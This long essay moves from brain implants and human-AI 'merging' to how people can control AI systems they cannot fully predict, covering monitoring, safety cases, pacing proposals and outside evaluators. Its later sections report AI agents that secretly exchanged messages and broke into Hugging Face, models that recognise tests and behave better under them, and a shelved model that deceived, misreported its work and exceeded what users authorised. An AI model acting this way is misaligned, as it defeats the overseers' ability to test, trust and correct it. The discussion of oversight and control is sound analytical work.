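The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts a much closer union in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), with tiny robots connecting the brain's outer layer to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. Elon Musk argues that people will become irrelevant unless they merge with machines. As The Conversation summarises his argument, a fast enough connection would let people use machine learning directly and help the machine with tasks it does badly, such as judgements that depend on context. Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Musk thinks Neuralink's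 first patient may point to a future in which humans and machines become one.

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav found no clear account of what "merging" with an AI would involve. A person might rate possible outcomes while the AI worked out how to reach the best ones, or she might make the long-term plans and leave the short-term ones to the AI. She might also be able to overrule its actions. To predict what the combination would do, an observer would need to know the person's values in the first arrangement and her plans in the second. niplav argues that most of these proposals only speed up what someone could already do at a keyboard.

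### What implants could do by late 2026

Neuralink's main implant records activity in the parts of the brain that control the hands and arms, and software turns that activity into computer commands. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own publications, reports 21 participants in January 2026. At the end of October, no regulator had approved the device. Users begin by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. Several have matched the 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person transmits with a mouse. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million.

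The closest thing to a merger so far is a prototype that connects the implant to Grok, an AI agent from Musk's company xAI. The Russian article *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) describes a test at the home of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, who can no longer move or speak unaided. He says "Hey, Neuralink" in his head and states a task, and Grok takes control of his computer to carry out the task. The software can also detect when he is trying to speak, so he doesn't have to press a button.

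One participant in Neuralink's speech trial produced 75 words a minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent. If that is the share of words that were wrong, and the errors were independent, about 45 per cent of ten-word instructions would contain at least one mistake before the user corrected them. A user of another implant, described in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, typed more slowly, at 22 words a minute, but with only 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that Neuralink has tested the Grok connection with only one person and hasn't published detailed figures on its reliability.

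In this arrangement, Grok is an ordinary AI agent that receives its instructions in an unusual way. The implant carries signals out of the brain, and the man watches the screen to see what Grok has done. If the computer does something strange, he may have wanted it, the software may have decoded his signals incorrectly, or Grok may have chosen badly. An investigator could usually tell which by asking him and comparing the decoded instruction with Grok's actions. That would be much harder if the machine could also change what he wanted.

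Neuralink has also found that what its software learns from one brain can help it read another. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which the company transferred a model from one participant to another and left 99 per cent of its weights unchanged. The model still worked better than the second participant's existing one, so the likeness between the two people helped the software even though it resembles neither of them.

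### The argument of 1998

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed on an email list whether people could understand posthumans, the enhanced or artificial beings that might succeed humans. Hal Finney started from a popular analogy that posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects. The analogy implies that people would understand nothing about posthumans, since insects understand nothing about people.

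Finney objected that insects probably don't understand anything, so we can learn little from their failure to understand people. But they do have a model of the world built into their behaviour. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. He thought this model worked fairly well for people, at the level of detail it attempts. Butterflies avoid people as they avoid other large animals, which is sensible because some people try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived on or around people. By analogy, people might correctly predict a few simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything about their thoughts.

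This answers the claim that posthumans would be completely unpredictable, but it isn't very reassuring. A butterfly's model helps it escape a net but not a farmer who ploughs up the meadow. Insects also acquired their models through natural selection, as many insects with worse models died. People would want to learn about posthumans without so many deaths.

In *Re: The Singularity* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson liked Finney's analysis but thought the ant analogy raised a different problem. In his view, people kill ants because ants are of no use to them. We would love ants if we could offer them a cup of syrup for clearing the dust from an area marked in chalk. They could do the work, but we have no way to ask them. Hanson thought posthumans would be able to ask people, because human language is general enough to explain almost any task a person could do. If so, people could also ask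 posthumans about their plans, though people would have to judge whether the answers were honest.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, reduced the problem to whether superintelligences would still need to use resources efficiently, whether they would value humans and, if they did, whether they would upgrade humans by force. The answers would determine whether people died, stayed as they were or became something else. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question and said that the arguments changed from month to month. Forecasting posthumans even at Finney's coarse level may therefore be too hard. The butterfly has an easier task, because flying away is a good response to almost any large animal.

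By then, Vinge preferred to say that progress under superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier progress. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson had few objections to this wording and turned to timing. Most people would accept that our descendants might be very hard to imagine in a billion years, but Vinge expected a change that large within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

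Vinge still compared the likely gap with the one between a person and a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish. The goldfish is a poor comparison because it can't think abstractly about any mind, while people can reason about minds quite unlike their own. He also suggested that enhanced people might cope easily with the change. Merged minds might then be able to predict one another even if nobody else could understand them.

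### Whether the human part would keep the whole familiar

A merged mind might remain familiar because part of it was human. In *Re: Posthumans in Nature* (1999), Yudkowsky counted hybrids of humans and computers as "us" because he thought their basic style of thinking would be much the same. A merged mind might still have a body that needed sleep, a family it loved and a grudge against a former colleague. People who knew about these could use them to predict its behavior.

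Damien Sullivan made a similar argument in the 1998 exchange. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. He saw a company as already a kind of superintelligence, whose chief executive makes decisions based on more information processing than any one person could do. Outsiders can still predict much of what companies do, such as raising prices when costs rise. But companies are made up of people who explain things to one another in human language, which a merged mind might not need to do.

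The opposite hypothesis is that connecting a person and a machine would produce behaviour that neither shows alone. Vinge asked what would happen when pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and when self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit a problem. An observer might then not know how many agents there were, let alone what each wanted.

A merged mind could also look familiar but make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. The Conversation describes a hypothetical airport guard whose implant scans faces for security risks. Changing an image by less than 1 per cent can make some recognition systems mistake a person for a bicycle. Even colleagues who know the guard well might not foresee that a passenger could exploit such a flaw to get past her.

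Researchers could test the two hypotheses by giving the same decisions to the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. If the joint choice nearly always matched what one of them had chosen alone, knowing how each decides would make the pair much easier to predict. If it often matched neither, the connection would have added something new.

### Uncertainty that comes from the connection

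Even if every joint choice matches one of the parts, the combination can be harder to predict than either. Suppose that an observer knows exactly what the person and the machine would each choose. They disagree in 30 per cent of cases, and in 60 per cent of those the whole follows the machine, at random. The observer's best strategy is to predict the machine's choice every time. She will be right whenever the two agree and in 60 per cent of the cases where they don't:

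0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88

She is wrong 12 per cent of the time, although she would never be wrong about the person or the machine alone. More generally, if the two disagree in a share d of cases and the whole follows the machine in a share m of those, where m is at least a half, her accuracy is

1 − d(1 − m)

At the same rate of disagreement, her accuracy is lowest, at 85 per cent, when the person and the machine prevail equally often. If the pair chose a third option in a tenth of its disagreements and followed the machine in 60 per cent of the rest, her accuracy would fall from 88 to about 86 per cent.

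The example depends on each disagreement being settled at random. The observer would be right every time if the machine always prevailed, or if the more confident part always prevailed and she could measure each part's confidence. niplav argues that an AI with its own goals would have a reason to remove the influence of a person who could interfere with those goals. Removing that influence would make the combination more predictable, but in an unwelcome way.

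Connecting a person to a machine can also reduce uncertainty about what will happen. A distracted driver may or may not brake for a pedestrian, but if her car brakes automatically whenever she doesn't, we can predict that it will stop without knowing whether she noticed the pedestrian.

### How people and AI perform together

Chess players soon formed the human-computer teams that Vinge had suggested. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but the match with computers ended 3–3. A forecast based only on their earlier results would have been badly wrong.

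In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains, though far fewer experiments had studied these.

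Two of the tasks show how much the result can vary even when the AI is equally accurate.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors found a pattern that helps explain the difference. People and AI working together tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI's answer instead of their own. A team can beat both its members just by choosing well between their answers, so the success with birds doesn't require behaviour that neither member shows alone.

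The experiments ended in mid-2023. AI systems have improved greatly since, so the AI will more often outperform the person, which makes cases like the hotel reviews more likely. In a study that Ethan Goh and colleagues published later in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Studying the doctors would therefore have been a better way to predict their scores with GPT-4 than studying GPT-4. This fits the view that a combination of person and machine stays familiar because part of it is human.

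How well a person works alone doesn't always predict how well they will work with an AI. Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann (2025) had 667 people solve problems both alone and with an AI. Those who were better at working out other people's points of view did better with the AI, but not when they worked alone. An observer would have needed to know about this skill to predict how well a person would do with the AI.

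All these studies measured how well the combinations performed, but a team that is right 90 per cent of the time may still make errors that are hard to predict. The participants could also read the AI's suggestions and reject them. In a closer merger, the person might not be able to tell the AI's suggestions from her own hunches.

### When a device changes the person

Deep brain stimulation gives some idea of what might happen if a machine could act on the brain directly. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a device sends electrical pulses through them to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. These devices can change what a person wants, even though they don't reason.

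In 2004 Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became manic when his brain stimulator was on. When it was off, he was mentally competent but severely disabled. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he decided to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music after he began brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. When the battery ran down, he went back to the music he had liked before.

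His friends could hardly have predicted this from knowing him, nor could an engineer from knowing the device. The 88 per cent figure assumes that each part would go on choosing as it did alone, and this case undermines that assumption. If a connection changes the person, years of observing her beforehand become a less reliable guide to what she will choose.

These are single cases. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that writers on ethics had claimed far more about personality change than first-hand evidence supported. The effects of stimulation in Parkinson's disease are also hard to separate from those of the illness and the drugs that treat it. But doctors can switch a stimulator off and on and see what changes. After doing this a few times, they could predict the effect without knowing why it occurred, much as Pfungst learned to start and stop Clever Hans's tapping.

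Similar implants can affect people's sense of control differently. In 2019 Gilbert and colleagues published interviews with six people whose implants had warned them of epileptic seizures. One felt that the device had become part of her, while another felt that it left her with no control. An observer could predict, for instance, that both would take precautions after a warning, without knowing which of them felt at one with the device.

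### Thinking with a notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that people already think partly with things outside their heads. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, which is on 53rd Street. Inga, who wants to go there too, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. For the notebook to count as part of his mind, they required that he always have it with him, can easily consult it and automatically trust what he finds there.

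Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. The disagreement makes little difference to a forecaster. If a prankster changes the address in Otto's notebook to 43rd Street, Otto will go there, so anyone predicting where he will go should read the notebook, whether or not it is part of his mind.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, a merged mind is less new than it sounds, because people have always had to predict minds that extend into objects, and they have managed reasonably well. But Otto's notebook contains only what somebody has written in it, while an AI can produce answers that nobody has seen before, and its developer can replace it overnight. An observer could still ask a copy of the AI the same question. This would help most if she also knew what else the person had told it, since that might change the answer.

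### Whether the person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that someone who merged with a machine would survive. Kurzweil regards a person as a pattern of information, which could continue in a different material. In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider objects that a pattern can be copied. If a machine scanned a woman's brain and built a duplicate while she was alive, she and the duplicate would both have her pattern, but they couldn't both be her. So sharing a person's pattern is not enough to be that person. Enhancements would also alter the pattern, and nobody has established how much it could change before the original person was gone. If a person instead depends on her living brain, replacing it with chips piece by piece would at some point end her life, even if the result still responded to her name.

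Vinge had a related worry about minds that live for thousands of years. Such a mind would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and he wondered what fellow feeling it could have with the person it had once been. In 1998 he compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, but we wouldn't normally call the child an enhanced embryo.

Whether a mind survives and whether others can predict it are separate questions. Schneider's duplicate might behave just as the woman would have, so her friends could predict it well even if it wasn't her. The man who started listening to Johnny Cash was presumably still the same man, but his friends would have been wrong about what he wanted to listen to.

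Schneider has also suggested using implants to find out whether a machine can be conscious. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), she proposes replacing a part of the brain involved in conscious functions, such as attention, with a chip and seeing whether the person loses some kind of experience. But if the chip did everything the original tissue did, the person would describe their experience just as before. Friends could predict those descriptions as well as ever, but they couldn't tell from them whether the person still felt anything.

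## Controlling systems that are only partly understood

According to the last step of the argument, people will struggle to control whatever they cannot anticipate. Whether that is true depends on what control requires. It could require any of these:

- knowing in advance each thing the system will do
- knowing the limits within which its actions will fall
- noticing a bad action and stopping it before it does serious harm.

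A driving instructor can keep a lesson safe without foreseeing everything the beginner will do. She takes him to a walled car park, in a car with a second brake pedal on her side. She doesn't know when he will stall or turn left instead of right, but she knows the car can't leave the car park, and she brakes if he heads for the wall.

To rely on the wall and the brake, the instructor still has to make predictions, though simpler ones than how her pupil will drive. She has to be right that the wall would stop the car at any speed it could reach there. She also has to brake in time, so a pupil who drives faster is harder to control even if he is no harder to predict. If she takes a second to react, the car travels about 4.5 metres in that time at 10 miles an hour and about 27 metres at 60.

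According to Vinge's principle, nobody can predict every move of an agent that is better than they are at what it does. People who want to control such an agent therefore have to rely on limiting what it can do and stopping it in time. Both can fail if people underestimate the agent, as OpenAI did when agents it meant to work alone found a way to exchange messages.

### Working animals and medicines

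People worked with horses and elephants for thousands of years without a science of animal minds. A carter puts blinkers on his horse to block its view of things behind it that might frighten it, and he holds the reins in case something frightens it anyway. Adult male elephants periodically go through musth, which can make them dangerously aggressive. Handlers couldn't have said whom an elephant would attack, but they learned to watch for a dark secretion on the side of its head and to chain it until musth passed, long before biologists linked musth to a surge of testosterone.

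This control was never complete, and bolting horses and elephants in musth have killed many people. But one animal can hurt only so many people before it tires or somebody stops it, and it doesn't teach thousands of others how to escape. A handler's experience also stays useful from one generation to the next, because a foal will grow about as strong as its parents and be frightened by much the same things.

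Medicines are a closer precedent, because regulators approve them mainly on test results. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Researchers still disagree about how lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Lithium is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones, but doctors can manage this risk without knowing how the drug works. They measure its concentration in the patient's blood and reduce the dose if it gets too close to the known safe limit.

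Statistics can tell us how much a clean test result is worth. Suppose that n patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true risk to each patient is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of such a result is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A trial of 3,000 patients without a death is compatible with a risk of one death in every 1,000. Developers can test a language model far more often than a drug company can test a drug. If a model did nothing seriously wrong in 300,000 tests, its risk per task would probably be below 1 in 100,000. But if users gave it 10 million tasks a day, it could still fail seriously 100 times a day.

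The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble later use. In the late 1950s drug companies sold thalidomide as a safe sedative without properly testing its use in early pregnancy. It caused severe defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it at that stage. More trials on other adults would not have revealed the danger, but someone who knew how the drug acts on an embryo could have foreseen it. An explanation is therefore most useful when a treatment or a machine is used in conditions that nobody has tried.

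### New versions, speed and being watched

The aspirin on sale today is the same molecule as in 1899, but developers often replace a language model within months. Tests of the old model are then weaker evidence about the new one, because even a little extra training can change behaviour in unexpected ways, as the experiments on insecure code showed. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an example of this problem from chess. In 1996 Garry Kasparov lost his first game against an early version of Deep Blue but won the match by working out the program's priorities and giving it no concrete goal to calculate towards. He concluded that he probably had a few years left before a machine overtook him, but he lost to Deep Blue the following year.

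AI systems can also act faster than their overseers. After the July attack, OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. By late September the target for flagging odd behaviour was 15 minutes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

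A response within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the two-day attack on Hugging Face, but far too slow to stop an agent that had got hold of a hospital's records from deleting them. Harm from a medicine usually builds up one patient at a time, but thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake in the same minute.

Another difference from drug trials is that some language models can detect when they are being tested, and they may behave better as a result. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported this of an Anthropic model in 2025. This undermines the 3/n calculation, because 300,000 tests that a model recognises could be poor evidence of how it acts the rest of the time. Physical and software barriers work whether or not the agent knows it is being watched, but developers have to test the barriers too. OpenAI does this partly by having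 teams of its strongest models try to break out, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If those models didn't try their hardest, the barriers would look stronger than they are.

### Stop, slow down or treat AI as a normal technology

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should build much more powerful AI while its makers don't understand what goals training produces. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for an international ban. They expect such an AI to be indifferent to people and to kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else. They think it would be anthropomorphism to expect AI to resent people. They also don't expect it to carry on blindly with a task, because a capable enough system would know exactly what its operators had meant.

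They confidently forecast the result, as Yudkowsky did for Kasparov's games, so their case doesn't depend on AI being unpredictable in every respect. That forecast also explains why the precedents of animals and medicines would not reassure them. People learned to handle elephants and test drugs by surviving their mistakes, but a superintelligence that escaped might leave nobody to learn from it.

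This is a strong reason for caution if training tends to produce goals that conflict with human survival and one failure could be irreversible. Both conditions are disputed. If a language model is mainly a character learned from human writing, its goals may be closer to human ones than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. The July attack ended when Hugging Face shut the agents out, so that failure was reversible. But Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about much stronger systems, and the July failure is weak evidence about those.

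Pachocki wants developers to build stronger systems only as fast as their confidence in safety allows. He writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and that one is unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to check how their models behave, and he expects limited confidence in monitoring to hold back progress more and more. In September 2026 he judged that no company had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants compulsory safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He thinks the best argument for moving quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI.

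Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, reached a similar position a few days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind about speed because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and because the July agents had behaved in a way that could have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

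Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work on the inside, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he added an outline for legislation. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

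Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Amodei's proposal for laws to slow frontier AI. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could use it for safety work but not to help build the next one. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be. Meanwhile, Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

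Anthropic has also adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. He optimistically assumes that self-improving AI would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time that Amodei says would make a large difference. Even that estimate is generous, since a company could keep using its older models to build the next one while it waited. Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop.

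Some legislators agree with him. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Other critics object to who would set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei also says self-regulation is not enough, since one careless company could endanger everybody.

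Measuring confidence is a harder problem for any plan of this kind. If developers slow down until their tests look reassuring, the plan is only as good as the tests, and models that recognise tests could make the results look reassuring too soon. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest proposal, which addresses part of this problem. Developers would have to pass safety checks before going beyond an agreed level of capability, and the first check would be how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not yet specified the level or how a developer would pass.

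The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that controlling AI depends on understanding it as a mind. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it with electricity and the internet. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because a system will first have to prove reliable in less important work. Meanwhile, engineers can restrict the system's access, monitor it, audit it and build in ways to shut it off, as they do with other machines.

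In OpenAI's tests after the July attack, a model attacked far less often when it had ChatGPT's instructions and software, which suggests that such ordinary measures matter. Familiar failures of security management also preceded the attack.

But the attack is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's agents at all, and they still broke in. A system's good record in unimportant work is a guide to how it will do important work only if it behaves the same way in both, and researchers find that hard to predict. Much of the disagreement with Pachocki and Amodei is therefore about whether engineers can improve barriers and monitoring as fast as the systems get better at evading them.

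### Holding back a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model no longer showed an earlier tendency to be lazy, but in internal tests it was deceptive more often than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

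To make this decision, OpenAI only had to compare the rate of deception with a standard. It didn't have to explain the deception or predict when it would happen next. It also matters less than usual here whether the model recognized the test, because models that do generally behave better. A bad result is therefore probably real, while a good one might be misleading, so test results are a sounder basis for holding a model back than for releasing it.

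However, a model that the public can't use may still be running inside the company, like the research model behind most of the July attack. Elon Musk, who also endorsed Amodei's call, thought that companies might withhold new capabilities from the public but that research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

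### Safety cases before training

On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal for addressing the risk inside the company. It would require structured safety documents before any of OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that AI developers use it when deciding whether to develop or deploy a system. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

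The documents would cover how the company trains a model to behave well, confines it and monitors it. Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in the Chinese article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026). Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The company also has to be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

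A safety case of this kind needs evidence that the barriers will hold and that monitors will catch what gets past them, but it doesn't need a forecast of each action. The dissenting report is a sensible addition, since people who want a training run to go ahead may not look hard for reasons to stop it. The automatic pause would have been less useful in June, because staff responded to the alarm about the agents' messages but misjudged how serious it was, and a rule about response times can't correct that mistake. Another weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

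By November OpenAI was training its most advanced models without a live internet connection. It said it did this because it could not yet fully rely on the models' alignment to prevent harm.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to give people outside a company some reason to believe its safety claims. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. He committed Anthropic to the idea in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei wants the evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

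In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

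This improves on the brief outside investigation of the July attack, which did not cover the agents' training. Evaluators who stay for months could follow a model through training and see whether staff acted on alarms. But the companies choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks the access so far falls short of what the companies promised. He also doubts that compulsory risk reports and audits would achieve much, because a company could satisfy the letter of the law without revealing what mattered. Amodei now proposes giving regulators the power to block a model, which would let them act on what the evaluators found.
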